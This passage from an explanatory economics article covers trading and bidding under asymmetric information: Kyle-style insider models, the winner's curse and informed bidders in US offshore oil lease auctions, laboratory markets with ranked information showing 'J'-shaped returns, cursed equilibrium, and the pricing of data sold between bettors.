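Two insiders who both know the value trade heavily in the first round, because each can exploit whatever information the other leaves unused. Ann and Bob have less reason to hurry when each knows a separate part of the value. They are also more cautious in the second and final round than a single insider would be. Everyone can roughly infer the sum of the two parts from the first price, so if one part is higher than the market's estimate, the other is probably lower. For every $5 by which Ann's part exceeds the market's estimate, she expects Bob's to fall short by $1. They therefore reveal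 only 44% of the remaining variance in that round, whereas a single insider would reveal half.

These examples assume that the insiders' information is symmetric. *Strategic Trading in Informationally Complex Environments* (Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov, 2014) studies a single round of trading in which the signals and the value can be correlated in almost any way.

### Uncertain insiders and noise traders who watch prices

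An insider with only a forecast can treat it as the true value if she does not mind risk. If her forecasts have a standard deviation of 8 instead of 10, the price impact falls to 0.08 and her average profit to 200, but the equilibrium is otherwise the same. Chhaibi, Ekren and Noh (2025), in *Solvability of the Gaussian Kyle Model with Imperfect Information and Risk Aversion*, point out that this shortcut fails if she dislikes risk. The more shares she holds when the true value becomes public, the more she could lose if her forecast is wrong. Chhaibi and colleagues found an equilibrium in which prices become less volatile and less sensitive to orders as her uncertainty increases.

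Kyle's noise traders ignore the price, but many real investors respond to it. *A Continuous-Time Kyle Model with Price-Responsive Traders* (Noh, 2026) adds some traders who buy after the price rises and others who buy after it falls. The market maker then has to work out how much of the total order is a reaction to earlier prices. When these reactions are weak, there is only one equilibrium in linear strategies, and it is close to Kyle's. When they are strong, they can amplify price movements, and there may be several equilibria.

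### When the market maker sees orders less clearly

Some cryptocurrency exchanges hide their customers' orders, even from the program that sets the price. Nakamura (2026), in *The Privacy Subsidy*, studied a program that sees the total order only after the exchange has added random noise to it. The program sets the best price it can from this blurred total but has to fill the real orders. If the added noise has a standard deviation of σ_ε, the price impact becomes

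$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma_v}{2\sqrt{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}}$$

In our example, the average profits are:

| Standard deviation of the added noise | Price impact | Shares the insider orders per dollar | Insider | Noise traders | Market maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 5 | 250 | −250 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.071 | 7.1 | 354 | −177 | −177 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 11.2 | 559 | −112 | −447 |

The price reacts less to each order, so the insider orders more. These effects cancel out, and the price still reveals half of what she knows. She and the noise traders gain at the market maker's expense. The added noise hides the insider as well as extra noise traders would, but the market maker earns nothing from it.

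Competition between market makers would not solve this problem. A market maker could break even by keeping the price impact at 0.1, but that would overreact to the blurred total, and a rival with the same information could offer a better price. The exchange therefore has to cover the loss another way, such as through a fee. Nakamura shows that if traders did not change their orders, a fee proportional to the number of shares traded would exactly cancel what each side had gained from the added noise. A real fee would discourage some trades, and Nakamura does not determine its full effect.

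Nakamura roughly estimates the cost for a bitcoin market in which the price has a standard deviation of $3,000 a day and the noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 bitcoins. Adding an equal amount of noise would cost the exchange about $1.06 million a day. The exchange would avoid this loss if it instead combined many orders and showed the program their exact total, because the program would then set its price using the same total it had to fill.

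## What happens in an auction when one bidder knows the value?

In Kyle's model, noise traders make it possible for others to trade with someone who knows more. In oil lease auctions, firms that know little about a field still bid against firms that know a lot, even though there are no noise traders. In theory, the less informed firms can break even if their bids are unpredictable, and data from American offshore auctions largely fit this prediction.

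### The winner's curse

An object has a common value if it is worth the same to every bidder, even if they don't know how much. An oil field comes close to having a common value because, as *Auctioning Resource Rights* (Hendricks and Porter, 2014) explains, oil firms face similar drilling costs and prices, so they disagree mainly about how much oil there is and where. A painting that people buy to enjoy does not have a common value, because tastes differ.

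In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. Suppose several firms bid for an oil field in this way. Each firm's estimate is equally likely to be $3 million too high or $3 million too low, the errors are independent, and every firm bids its estimate minus the same fixed amount. The firm with the highest estimate then wins:

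| Number of firms | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the winning estimate | 0 | +$1.5 million | +$2.6 million | +$3.0 million |

Each firm's estimate is right on average, but the winning estimate is usually too high, a problem economists call the winner's curse. With four firms, each has to bid at least $2.6 million below its estimate to avoid losing money on average. The winner's curse is a kind of adverse selection, since a firm tends to win the fields that its rivals think are poor. To allow for it, a bidder should value the field as if every other firm had a lower estimate.

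According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), Robert Wilson gave the first rigorous analysis of the winner's curse in 1969. Capen and colleagues presented the first evidence of it in 1971, from auctions of offshore oil leases. In laboratory experiments, inexperienced bidders often fail to allow for it.

### One informed bidder

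The winner's curse is worse for a bidder whose rival knows the exact value. In *Competitive bidding and proprietary information*, Engelbrecht-Wiggans, Milgrom and Weber (1983) solved an auction in which one bidder has private information and the others have only public information.

Suppose a field's value, v, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Ann knows v, but Bob knows only the range. In equilibrium, Ann bids v/2, and Bob chooses a bid at random, with every amount between 0 and 1/2 equally likely.

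If Ann bids b, up to 1/2, she beats Bob with probability 2b. Her expected profit on a field worth v is 2b(v − b), which is highest when b = v/2. Her expected profit is then v²/2, which averages 1/6 across all values of the field.

If Bob bids b, he wins when v/2 is less than b, which means the field is worth less than 2b. Such fields are worth b on average, which is what he pays, so he expects to break even with any bid up to 1/2. If he bids more than that, he always wins but pays more than the field's average value of 1/2.

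The field is worth 1/2 on average and Ann keeps 1/6, so the seller receives 1/3. Ann and Bob win equally often and pay the same average price, but Ann wins better fields:

| Winner | Share of auctions won | Average value of the fields won | Average price paid | Average profit per win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Bob | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The same method works for other distributions of values. Ann bids the average of all the values below the true one, and Bob's bids have the same distribution as hers. If there are several uninformed bidders, the highest of their bids has this distribution, so Ann's plan and the seller's income do not change.

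Ann profits from knowing the value only if Bob does not know it too:

| Who knows the value | Ann's average profit | Bob's average profit | Seller's average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Ann only | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

If both bidders know the value, they both bid v, because either could profitably outbid a rival who offered less. If neither knows it, they both bid 1/2 for the same reason. Ann's information therefore costs the seller 1/6 on average and Bob nothing. Bob would gain nothing by learning the value if Ann knew he had learned it. If she didn't know, he could bid just above her bid of v/2 every time and earn an average of 1/4.

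### Why Bob randomises, and why he bids at all

If Bob always bid 0.3, Ann would bid slightly more whenever the field was worth more than 0.3 and let him win otherwise. He would then pay 0.3 for a field worth 0.15 on average. Any other predictable bid above zero would lose him money in the same way.

There is no equilibrium in which Bob always stays out. If Ann expected him to, she would bid almost nothing, and Bob could then win a field worth 1/2 on average by bidding slightly more. When he randomises, Ann has to bid high enough to have a reasonable chance of winning, and she sometimes loses a valuable field. Bob's gains on these fields make up for his losses on the poor ones.

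In *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information*, Hendricks and Porter (1988) acknowledge that real firms do not choose their bids at random, but argue that the random bids in the model can represent firms with slightly different private estimates. Each firm's estimate determines its bid, but its rivals cannot predict the bid because they have not seen the estimate.

### A little private information

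Private estimates can also earn Bob a profit. Suppose he has a report on the field, and the chance that it is favourable rises steadily from 40% for a worthless field to 60% for a field worth 1. His average profit depends on what Ann knows about the report:

| What Ann knows about Bob's report | Bob's average profit |
|---|---|
| What it says | 0 |
| That he has one, but not what it says | About 0.004 |
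| Nothing, not even that he has one | About 0.017 |

A favourable report raises the field's average value from 0.5 to 0.533. If Ann does not know the report exists, she still bids half the field's value, so Bob can bid 0.5, win for certain and earn 0.033 on average. After an unfavourable report, he stays out. If Ann knows he has a report but cannot read it, she bids more for the most valuable fields, which removes most of his profit. If she can read it, she can adjust her bids to his beliefs, and he only breaks even.

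Bob earns nothing in the original auction because Ann knows everything he knows. If he had a signal that she couldn't see, he could profit even though she has perfect information about the field. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Wilson had already found in 1967 that a bidder with a noisy estimate can profit when bidding against someone who knows the value. Wilson later showed that if some of the less informed bidders have private estimates, anyone with only public information should not bid.

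### Oil leases next to known deposits

The United States government has auctioned leases to drill for oil and gas offshore since 1954. It divides the sea floor into tracts and sells each lease in a first-price sealed-bid auction. For most of this period, the winner also paid a royalty of one sixth of any revenue.

A wildcat tract is in an area where nobody has drilled, so all the bidders rely on seismic surveys. A drainage tract is next to one where a firm has already found oil or gas. The neighbouring tract's owner has usually drilled there and knows more about the rock than outsiders, who see only its production and their own survey results. Hendricks and Porter's 2014 review reports that, for leases sold before 1982, wells on adjacent tracts succeeded 62% of the time after a productive wildcat well and only 26% of the time after an unproductive one.

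Hendricks and Porter found in a 1988 study that the two kinds of tract had very different results between 1954 and 1969. Dollar figures below from studies of drainage tracts are in 1972 dollars unless stated otherwise.

| | Wildcat tracts | Drainage tracts |
|---|---|---|
| Number sold | 1,056 | 144 |
| Share that produced oil or gas | 36% | 60% |
| Average number of bidders | 3.46 | 2.73 |
| Average value after drilling costs | $5.27 million | $13.51 million |
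| Average winning bid | $2.67 million | $5.76 million |
| Average profit after royalties | $1.22 million | $4.63 million |

Drainage tracts were safer and more profitable, yet they attracted fewer bidders, as we would expect if outsiders feared bidding against someone who knew more.

To test this explanation, Hendricks and Porter studied the 114 drainage tracts next to federal tracts, for which they had records of the owners and the wells. They estimated each tract's value from its production up to 1980, using oil and gas prices at the time of the auction and subtracting drilling costs. They treated the owners of adjacent tracts as a single informed bidder and everyone else as uninformed.

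Their model includes the government's minimum price. In our example, a minimum of 0.1 would make Ann stay out if the field was worth less than 0.1. She would bid exactly 0.1 if it was worth between 0.1 and 0.2, and half its value if it was worth more. Bob would stay out 20% of the time, compared with 10% for Ann. The model's main predictions, and the results for the 114 tracts, were:

| Prediction | Result |
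|---|---|
| The informed bidder takes part more often | Neighbours bid on 83% of tracts, outsiders on 69% |
| The informed bidder wins at least half the tracts | Neighbours won 52% of all tracts and 62% of those they bid on |
| Uninformed bidders break even | Outsiders' average profit was about zero |
| They lose money when the informed bidder stays out and make money when it bids | Outsiders lost money on the 19 tracts without a neighbour's bid and made money on the others they won |
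| Some informed bids are exactly at the minimum price | No sign of this |

Neighbours kept about 44% of the value of the tracts they won, compared with 23% for the average winner of a wildcat tract. They made an average profit of $6.76 million on the 35 tracts where no outsider bid.

Neighbours' bids also predicted a tract's eventual value much better than outsiders' bids did. Together with public information, neighbours' bids explained 64% of the variation in value, while outsiders' bids and the same information explained only 15%. Both sets of bids together explained 70%.

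Outsiders may have had some useful private information. Hendricks and Porter concluded that outsiders' bids did not add a statistically significant amount of information, but they compared their test statistic of 3.22 with a threshold of 3.71, while the standard 5% threshold for a test of this size is about 2.2. Any such private information was probably limited, since in a separate analysis outsiders' bids had no significant relationship to a tract's value after adjusting for public information.

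### When the seller may reject low bids

A plausible reason for the missing bids at the minimum price is that bidders did not know the true minimum. The government usually announced a minimum of $25 an acre, or $62,500 for a typical drainage tract, but it often rejected higher bids. Hendricks, Porter and Wilson (1994), in *Auctions for Oil and Gas Leases with an Informed Bidder*, studied 295 drainage tracts offered between 1959 and 1979. The government rejected the highest bid on 58 of them, but on only 6 of the 122 tracts with a highest bid above $4 million. They therefore treated the true minimum price as random and unknown to bidders.

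In our example, suppose this secret minimum is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3, and is unrelated to the field's value. If Ann's only concern were rejection, she would choose b to maximise (v − b)(b − 0.1), which gives b = (v + 0.1)/2, up to a bid of 0.3. This is more than the v/2 she would bid to compete with Bob alone. The equilibrium bids are:

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| No bid | 10% | 60% |
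| Between 0.1 and 0.3, where the seller may reject the bid | 50% | 0 |
| Above 0.3, where the seller always accepts | 40% | 40% |

Bob never makes a low bid. If he bid 0.2, for example, he would beat Ann only when the field was worth less than 0.3, and he would lose money because such fields are worth 0.15 on average. Ann's bids above 0.3 are only half the field's value, because she no longer has to worry about rejection, so Bob has a chance to win good fields at a reasonable price.

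The bids on the 295 tracts show a similar pattern. Neighbours bid on 257 of them and outsiders on 168. More than 15% of the neighbours' highest bids were below $250,000, compared with less than 5% of the outsiders'. Above $4 million, the two groups' bids had roughly the same distribution.

Hendricks, Porter and Wilson call these tests informal. They had no data on tracts that received no bids and could not observe all the public information bidders had about each tract. The predicted match between the distributions at high bids is still useful evidence, because outsiders' reluctance to bid would not explain it on its own.

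### Did the neighbours collude?

Treating all the neighbours as one bidder is a strong assumption, since 74 of the 114 tracts in the 1988 study had more than one neighbouring firm. If two firms both know the value and compete, they bid away their profits, as the example with two informed bidders shows. But neighbours earned about as much on tracts with several neighbouring firms as on tracts with one.

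Hendricks and Porter think neighbours probably coordinated their bids. Fewer than a quarter of the 74 tracts received bids from more than one neighbour. Joint bidding was legal, and firms that shared an oil deposit often managed it together, which gave them a way to compensate a firm for not bidding. When several neighbours did bid, some may have submitted low bids just to convince the government that they were competing.

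Competing neighbours could still profit if each had only a noisy estimate of the value. But under plausible assumptions, each neighbour's bid should then rise with the number of neighbours, at least up to about four, whereas the actual bids fell. Hendricks and Porter could not rule out that one neighbour was well informed and the others knew little more than outsiders.

Collusion may be difficult when bidders have different estimates of a common value. *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse* shows that fear of the winner's curse can stop some members of a legal cartel from bidding, and that firms with high estimates may prefer no cartel. Collusion can also lower prices when no group knows more than another. Martin, Pesendorfer and Shannon found that bidders for oil and gas leases in New Mexico systematically bid too little compared with what the leases turned out to be worth, and that their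 decisions to take part were correlated. In the offshore auctions, the evidence for superior information is the difference between neighbours and outsiders, which low prices alone would not explain.

Another explanation is that a tract is worth more to a firm that already owns the one next to it. If two firms draw oil from the same deposit, each may pump too fast to get a larger share, and a firm that owns both tracts avoids this waste. But outsiders should still bid more for tracts with more oil, and the 1988 study found little sign of this. Hendricks, Porter and Wilson add that a difference in value would not explain why high bids from the two groups had the same distribution, unless the benefit of owning both tracts applied only to small deposits.

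### Later findings and remedies

Neighbours kept their advantage even when oil became more valuable. *Random Reservation Prices and Bidding Behavior in OCS Drainage Auctions* (Hendricks, Porter and Spady, 1989) found that neighbours and outsiders each took part and won at almost the same rates after 1969 as before, although higher oil prices had attracted many new bidders to wildcat auctions. The paper did not measure profits for the later period.

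In *Common Values, Unobserved Heterogeneity, and Endogenous Entry in U.S. Offshore Oil Lease Auctions*, Compiani, Haile and Castello Branco Sant'Anna confirmed that values in the offshore auctions have a common component and that bidders have private information. They also found that tracts differed in ways bidders could see but researchers could not, and showed that ignoring these differences hides evidence of common values. This supports Hendricks, Porter and Wilson's caution about their own tests.

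In 1983, the government began to offer thousands of tracts at a time instead of a few hundred. Hendricks and Porter's 2014 review reports that average auction income fell from about $15 million to about $1 million a tract, in 1982 dollars. Results from the earlier auctions may therefore be a poor guide to later ones.

Some of the neighbours' profits on drainage tracts may have been a return on their earlier bids for wildcat tracts, rather than a pure loss to the government. Hendricks, Tan and Porter (1993), in *Optimal Selling Strategies for Oil and Gas Leases with an Informed Buyer*, point out that firms probably bid more for wildcat tracts because they hoped to become well-informed neighbours later.

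They also considered how the government could get a better price. If it excluded the neighbours, the outsiders would all have the same information, and competition among them would eliminate their expected profits. In our example, the seller's income would rise from 1/3 to 1/2 if Ann could not bid and at least two uninformed bidders took part. The government could give the neighbour a small share of the profits in return for telling the winner whether the tract was worth drilling. But a neighbour could easily get around the ban by paying another firm to bid on its behalf.

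Selling the tract at a fixed price to a buyer chosen by lottery would make this problem worse. Whenever the tract was worth more than the price, the neighbour could enter through many firms and would probably win. Outsiders would then win mostly poor tracts and stop taking part. In a first-price auction, entering through many firms does not help the neighbour because only its highest bid counts, so outsiders can still compete.

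## Do returns rise with each step up in information?

Most market models have two ranks, the informed and the uninformed. If the informed traders beat the market average, the uninformed must fall below it, because traders can only win from each other. With three or more ranks, it is not obvious who loses to the traders at the top. In several laboratory markets, traders in the middle lost more than those at the bottom.

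### Why only the top rank should trade

Consider a market with five ranks, in which each trader knows everything that lower-ranked traders know. Everyone starts with the same amounts of cash and shares, nobody needs to trade, and the ranks are common knowledge. Huber, in *“J”-shaped returns to timing advantage in access to information*, explains why almost nobody should trade:

1. Traders in rank 1, the lowest, know that everyone outside their own rank is better informed. They should expect to lose by trading, so they keep what they have.
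2. Traders in rank 2 can work this out. They are now the worst informed of those who might trade, so they should stay out too.
3. The same reasoning removes ranks 3 and 4. Only rank 5 is left, and its members all have the same information.

Prices should then reflect everything that players at rank 5 know. Because everyone started with the same holdings, everyone should earn the same return. This argument applies the reasoning of the no-trade theorem to one rank at a time.

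The argument depends on the traders reasoning through several steps. Rank 4 stays out only if its members are confident that rank 3 will stay out. This in turn depends on rank 3's confidence in rank 2, and so on. Many students in the dirty-faces experiments failed at the second step of such a chain.

Huber's alternative prediction is "naïve trading", in which people act on their own estimates of a share's value and ignore what others might know. Those with the highest estimates buy from those with the lowest, and the price settles at the median of the five estimates.

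### Five ranks in the laboratory

Huber tested these predictions in 16 markets with 260 students. Each student started with 40 shares and 1,600 units of experimental money, and traded for 24 to 27 periods of 100 seconds each. Anyone could post an offer to buy or sell, or accept somebody else's. The computer assigned the ranks at random, and everyone knew how many traders held each rank.

| | First treatment | Second treatment | Third treatment |
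|---|---|---|---|
| Markets and traders | 5 markets of 20 | 5 markets of 20 | 6 markets of 10 |
| What rank 5 knew | This period's dividend and the next four | The same | The share's current value |
| What rank 1 knew | This period's dividend | The same | The share's value four periods earlier |
| Display of past prices | Table | Chart | Chart |
| Borrowing money or shares | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |
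| Payment based on | Wealth relative to the market average | The same | Final wealth |

In every treatment, each rank received its news one period before the rank below. The information was free and always correct.

The students traded heavily, averaging about 90 transactions each. Every student traded, and the ranks did not differ significantly in how much they traded. Rank 1 should not have traded at all, but its members traded about as often as the insiders in rank 5.

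Returns did not rise steadily with rank. Rank 5 earned the most overall, rank 1 earned close to the market average, and ranks 2 and 3 earned less than rank 1 in all three treatments. Huber calls this pattern a "J". The table gives the p-value for each pair of ranks, which is the probability of seeing at least as large a difference by chance if the two ranks' returns did not really differ:

| Ranks compared | First treatment | Second treatment | Third treatment |
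|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

Rank 5 earns higher returns than ranks 1, 2 and 3 in every treatment. Rank 1's lead over rank 2 disappears in the third treatment, and rank 4 is clearly ahead of rank 1 only in the first.

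The evidence that the lowest rank beats the middle ranks is weaker than these figures suggest. The test compares whole markets, and each treatment had only five or six. With five markets, an exact test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, even if one rank wins in all five, so the figures of 0.04 must be approximations. Exact p-values for rank 1's lead over ranks 2 and 3 would be between about 0.06 and 0.13, except for the 0.46, which would be higher still. The second treatment also reused the first treatment's dividends, so it repeats the test with new people but not new events. The pattern's appearance in three treatments is more convincing than any single comparison.

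### Why the middle might do worst

Huber's explanation is that old information can be better than fairly recent information when a share's value keeps changing direction. Suppose rank 5 knows the current value, rank 4 knows last period's, and so on down to rank 1, whose information is four periods old. Everyone trades naively at the median estimate. In the first row below, the value has risen by $1 a period. In the other two, it has cycled through $40, $42, $44 and $42.

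| | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | $40, sells | $41, sells | $42 | $43, buys | $44, buys | $42 |
| Top of the cycle | $44, buys | $42 | $40, sells | $42 | $44, buys | $42 |
| Bottom of the cycle | $40, sells | $42 | $44, buys | $42 | $40, sells | $42 |

During the steady rise, ranks 4 and 5 pay $42 for shares worth $44, and ranks 1 and 2 lose by selling to them. In the cycle, rank 1's information is so old that share values have returned to match it, so its members buy and sell at the same times as the insiders. Rank 3 loses to both groups.

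The trading records fit much of this account. Traders with the highest estimate in each period bought in 60% to 76% of their transactions, depending on the treatment. Average prices correlated more closely with the median estimate than with any single rank's information, and they lagged about two periods behind what rank 5 knew. Allowing traders to borrow money and shares did not remove the lag, so a lack of funds does not explain why prices failed to reflect the insiders' information.

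Huber also separated periods in which prices followed a trend from those in which they did not. During trends, ranks 1 and 2 did worst in every treatment. In the other periods, rank 3 did worst and rank 1 beat the market average.

But reversals may not be the whole explanation. Suppose the value is equally likely to rise or fall by $1 each period, whatever happened before. Traders whose estimate equals the price stay out. Everyone on the side of the market with fewer traders trades one share, and the others divide those trades equally among themselves. Averaging over every possible path gives:

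| | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average profit per period | −$0.38 | −$0.50 | −$0.13 | $0.38 | $0.63 |

Rank 1 loses slightly less than rank 2 but does worse than rank 3. Its members would break even only if the path had more reversals than a random path usually contains, or if they did something other than follow their own estimates. Huber's experiments used only a few paths, so luck may have played a part.

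An earlier explanation does not depend on reversals. Huber, Kirchler and Sutter ran seven markets, each with one trader at each of nine information ranks, for *Experimental Studies on the Value of Information in Financial Markets* (2004). Traders at the fifth rank did worst, while those at the lowest rank earned about the market average. They suggested that the worst-informed traders have so little to go on that they trade almost at random, so their mistakes are largely unrelated to everyone else's and hard to exploit. Traders in the middle share much of their information, so they tend to buy too late and sell too late together.

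The idea that having some information can be worse than having none goes back to an argument Klaus Schredelseker made in 1984. Someone who picks shares at random earns the market return on average, so if insiders earn more than that, the traders in between must earn less. Schredelseker later added that this harm lasts only while everyone keeps using their information. If traders can switch strategies, those in the middle will abandon their information until using it earns the same as picking at random.

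### Where other experiments differ

Huber, Kirchler and Sutter (2008), in *Is more information always better*, found that only the very best informed traders significantly outperformed those below them. Across a wide range, from having no information to having more than the average trader, learning more did not raise returns. This result is more modest than the "J", because the extra information was useless rather than harmful. Huber, Sutter and Kirchler (2005) reached the same conclusion in an earlier working paper, also called *Is more information always better?*, after varying both the kind of information and the way people traded.

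Stöckl and Kirchler (2010), in *Trading strategies and trading profits in experimental asset markets with cumulative information*, analysed eight markets with 80 students. There were again five ranks, but this time the lowest had no information at all. Average profits, as a percentage of the price of each share traded, were roughly:

| Age of the trader's information | All trades | When someone accepted the trader's offer | When the trader accepted someone's offer |
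|---|---|---|---|
| No information | −0.5% | 0.7% | −2.3% |
| Three periods old | −2.1% | −0.4% | −3.5% |
| Two periods old | −1.0% | 0.6% | −2.3% |
| One period old | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Current | 2.4% | 4.8% | 0.3% |

Traders with the oldest information did worst, earning significantly less than those with no information (p = 0.005). The gap between traders with no information and those with two-period-old information could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54). But in Huber's third treatment, traders whose information was four periods old did about as well as the market. The experiments all show that traders can do worse than others who have less information. Depending on the experiment, the traders who did worst were the second lowest of five ranks, the second and third lowest of five, or the middle of nine.

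The last two columns of the table suggest that the uninformed traders limited their losses by posting more offers than anyone else and waiting for others to accept them. This let them sell at slightly higher prices and buy at slightly lower ones. Traders with three-period-old information more often accepted existing offers. They lost most in the first 20 seconds of each period, about 4.6% per share, while the insiders were earning 5.5%.

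A trader's private information may also matter less than what she can see others do. Choo, Kaplan and Zhou (2025), in *Intermediaries and Information Aggregation in Fragmented Markets*, set up pairs of separate markets in Shanghai. One of three states was true, and the informed traders in each market knew a different one of the two false states. Intermediaries had no private information, but they could watch and trade in both markets. With six intermediaries and four informed traders in each market, the two groups earned similar amounts, but when there were only two intermediaries, they earned more than the informed traders. Intermediaries started with the worst information about the state, but by watching both markets they could work out which state was true, which neither informed group knew at the start.

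Dividing traders into several information ranks does not necessarily make prices less accurate. In *Bubbles and information*, Sutter, Huber and Kirchler (2008) ran 36 markets of a kind in which prices usually rise far above what a share is worth. In some of these markets, a third of the traders knew the next two dividends, a third knew only the next one, and a third knew neither. Bubbles were smaller there than in markets where either all traders or none knew the next dividend.

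### Neglecting what other people's actions reveal

The students knew that better-informed traders were in the market, but traded anyway. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) models this kind of mistake. A "cursed" player correctly predicts how often others will take each action, but underestimates how much those actions depend on what the others know.

A number χ (chi) between 0 and 1 measures the size of the mistake. Suppose another player takes action a, and t is one of the types that player might be. A cursed player's belief is a weighted average of the correct inference and no inference at all:

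$$\Pr\nolimits_\chi(t\mid a)=(1-\chi)\Pr(t\mid a)+\chi\Pr(t)$$

All these probabilities are also conditional on the player's own signal. In a cursed equilibrium, every type of every player chooses the best action given these beliefs. This is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium when χ is 0, while a player learns nothing from what others do when χ is 1. Eyster and Rabin proved that every finite game has a cursed equilibrium for each value of χ. Cursedness makes no difference if a player's payoff does not depend on other players' private information.

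Their introductory example is a used car with a fixed price of $1,000. The car is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $2,000 to its owner and $3,000 to the buyer. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so any car for sale is a lemon. A fully cursed buyer thinks that half the cars for sale are good and values such a car at $1,500. A buyer with a degree of cursedness χ values it at $1,500 × χ and buys if χ is above 2/3.

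In other games, a much smaller mistake is enough. One example is the earlier $1 bet about an oil field with five possible rock formations, which Ann wins from Bob if there is oil. In formation 3, Ann's own information puts the chance of oil at 2/3, but Bob's willingness to bet should lower her estimate to 1/2. If χ is 0.5, she lowers it only to 58%. Bob makes the same mistake in the other direction, so both expect to gain and they bet. They bet in formation 3 for any χ above zero. If χ is above about 0.82, they also bet in formations 2 and 4, where one of them loses an average of 50 cents.

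Eyster and Rabin compared their model with experiments on trade, auctions, voting and signalling. Except in one condition of one experiment, any χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted the data better than Bayesian Nash equilibrium. They acknowledge that the model makes unrealistic predictions in some settings, and that its predictions can change when a modeller describes the same game differently.

Huber's naïve traders behave much like fully cursed ones, acting on their own estimates without asking why somebody is willing to take the other side. The unravelling argument therefore fails at its first step, because traders at rank 1 see no reason to stay out. But cursedness alone does not explain the "J". If traders at all ranks are equally cursed, their returns still depend on how their estimates compare with the price.

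The original definition also treats each player's whole plan as a single choice, which suits a sealed bid better than a market where people keep reacting to one another. *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) extends it to games with several stages. Eyster, Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos applied the idea to financial markets (abstract in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* series). Their cursed traders rely more on their private signals than rational traders would, yet prices reflect those signals less, because the traders fail to learn from prices what others know.

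### Selling information to a lower rank

So far, the ranks have been fixed, but a well-informed trader might sell some of her information, which would move the buyer up a rank and create a new competitor. In *A Game-Theoretic Principle for Pricing Data as a Commodity*, Casaburi, Piccioli and Vivo (2025) work out when both sides would gain from such a sale.

In their model, at least three players each pay the same stake and bet on heads or tails. Those who are right split the pot equally, and if nobody is right, everyone gets their money back. The actual outcome may be something like whether a share price will rise, but the players treat it as the toss of a coin that may be biased. Everyone can see a public record of recent tosses. The seller also has a longer private record and can offer part of it to one buyer. A player who has seen H heads in R tosses estimates the probability of heads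 as (1 + H)/(2 + R).

Let U₁ and U₂ be the average winnings that the seller expects for herself and for the buyer. The seller's lowest price is what she loses by sharing, and the buyer's highest price is what the buyer gains:

$$\Psi_{\min}=U_1^{\text{before}}-U_1^{\text{after}},\qquad \Psi_{\max}=U_2^{\text{after}}-U_2^{\text{before}}$$

A sale is possible if the highest price is positive and at least as high as the lowest price.

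The players' bets can be worked out from the bottom of the hierarchy up. Players who have only the public record assume that everyone else has only that too. The buyer knows how these players will bet, but assumes that the seller has no more data than she has just sold. The seller knows what everyone believes and chooses her best reply.

Suppose there are five players with a stake of $100 each. The public record makes heads 50% likely, so players who have seen nothing else choose at random. The data on offer would lower the buyer's estimate to 25%. The prices then depend on the seller's own estimate, which comes from her full record:

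| Seller's estimate of heads | Seller's lowest price | Buyer's highest price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $31 | $39 | A sale benefits both |
| 35% | $24 | $11 | No sale |
| 43% | $12 | $37 | A sale benefits both |
| 50% | −$17 | $17 | Both gain even if the data is free |
| 65% | −$24 | −$11 | The seller would have to pay the buyer to take the data |
| 80% | −$31 | −$39 | No sale |

In the first row, the seller expects to win $56 by betting on tails if she keeps her data. If she shares it, the buyer also bets on tails and each expects to win $25, so the seller's expected winnings fall by $31. The buyer would have lost $14 on average without the data, so he or she gains $39. The other three players lose more than they would if the seller kept her data.

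When the seller's estimate is 50%, she has no advantage to protect. If she gives the data away, the buyer bets on tails and she bets on heads. They never split the pot with each other, so each expects to win $17, again at the other three's expense. When her estimate is 65% or 80%, she thinks the data will lead the buyer to bet on the wrong side.

A larger market makes sharing easier, because the seller and the buyer have more uninformed players to win from. If the seller's estimate is 40%, a sale is impossible with five players but possible with 12 or more. In a version where players also dislike uncertainty, the length of the record affects the price too, because a longer record makes the estimate more reliable.

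Casaburi and colleagues also describe a "blessing of ignorance", in which the least informed players earn the most. With five players and a seller's estimate of 40%, both the seller and the buyer bet on tails after sharing the data. They split the pot so often that each loses about $3 on average, while the other three gain about $2 each. But no voluntary sale would lead to this result. The seller and the buyer together never expect a loss before the sale, so if they expect one afterwards, no price can leave both of them better off. The least informed could benefit in this way only if the buyer got the data without a sale, such as through a leak.

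The buyer in this model is also rather trusting, because the seller calculates the buyer's highest price from a record the buyer has not seen. A real buyer might ask why the seller is offering this part of her record and not another, especially if she is willing to pay someone to take it. Casaburi and colleagues leave this question for later work.

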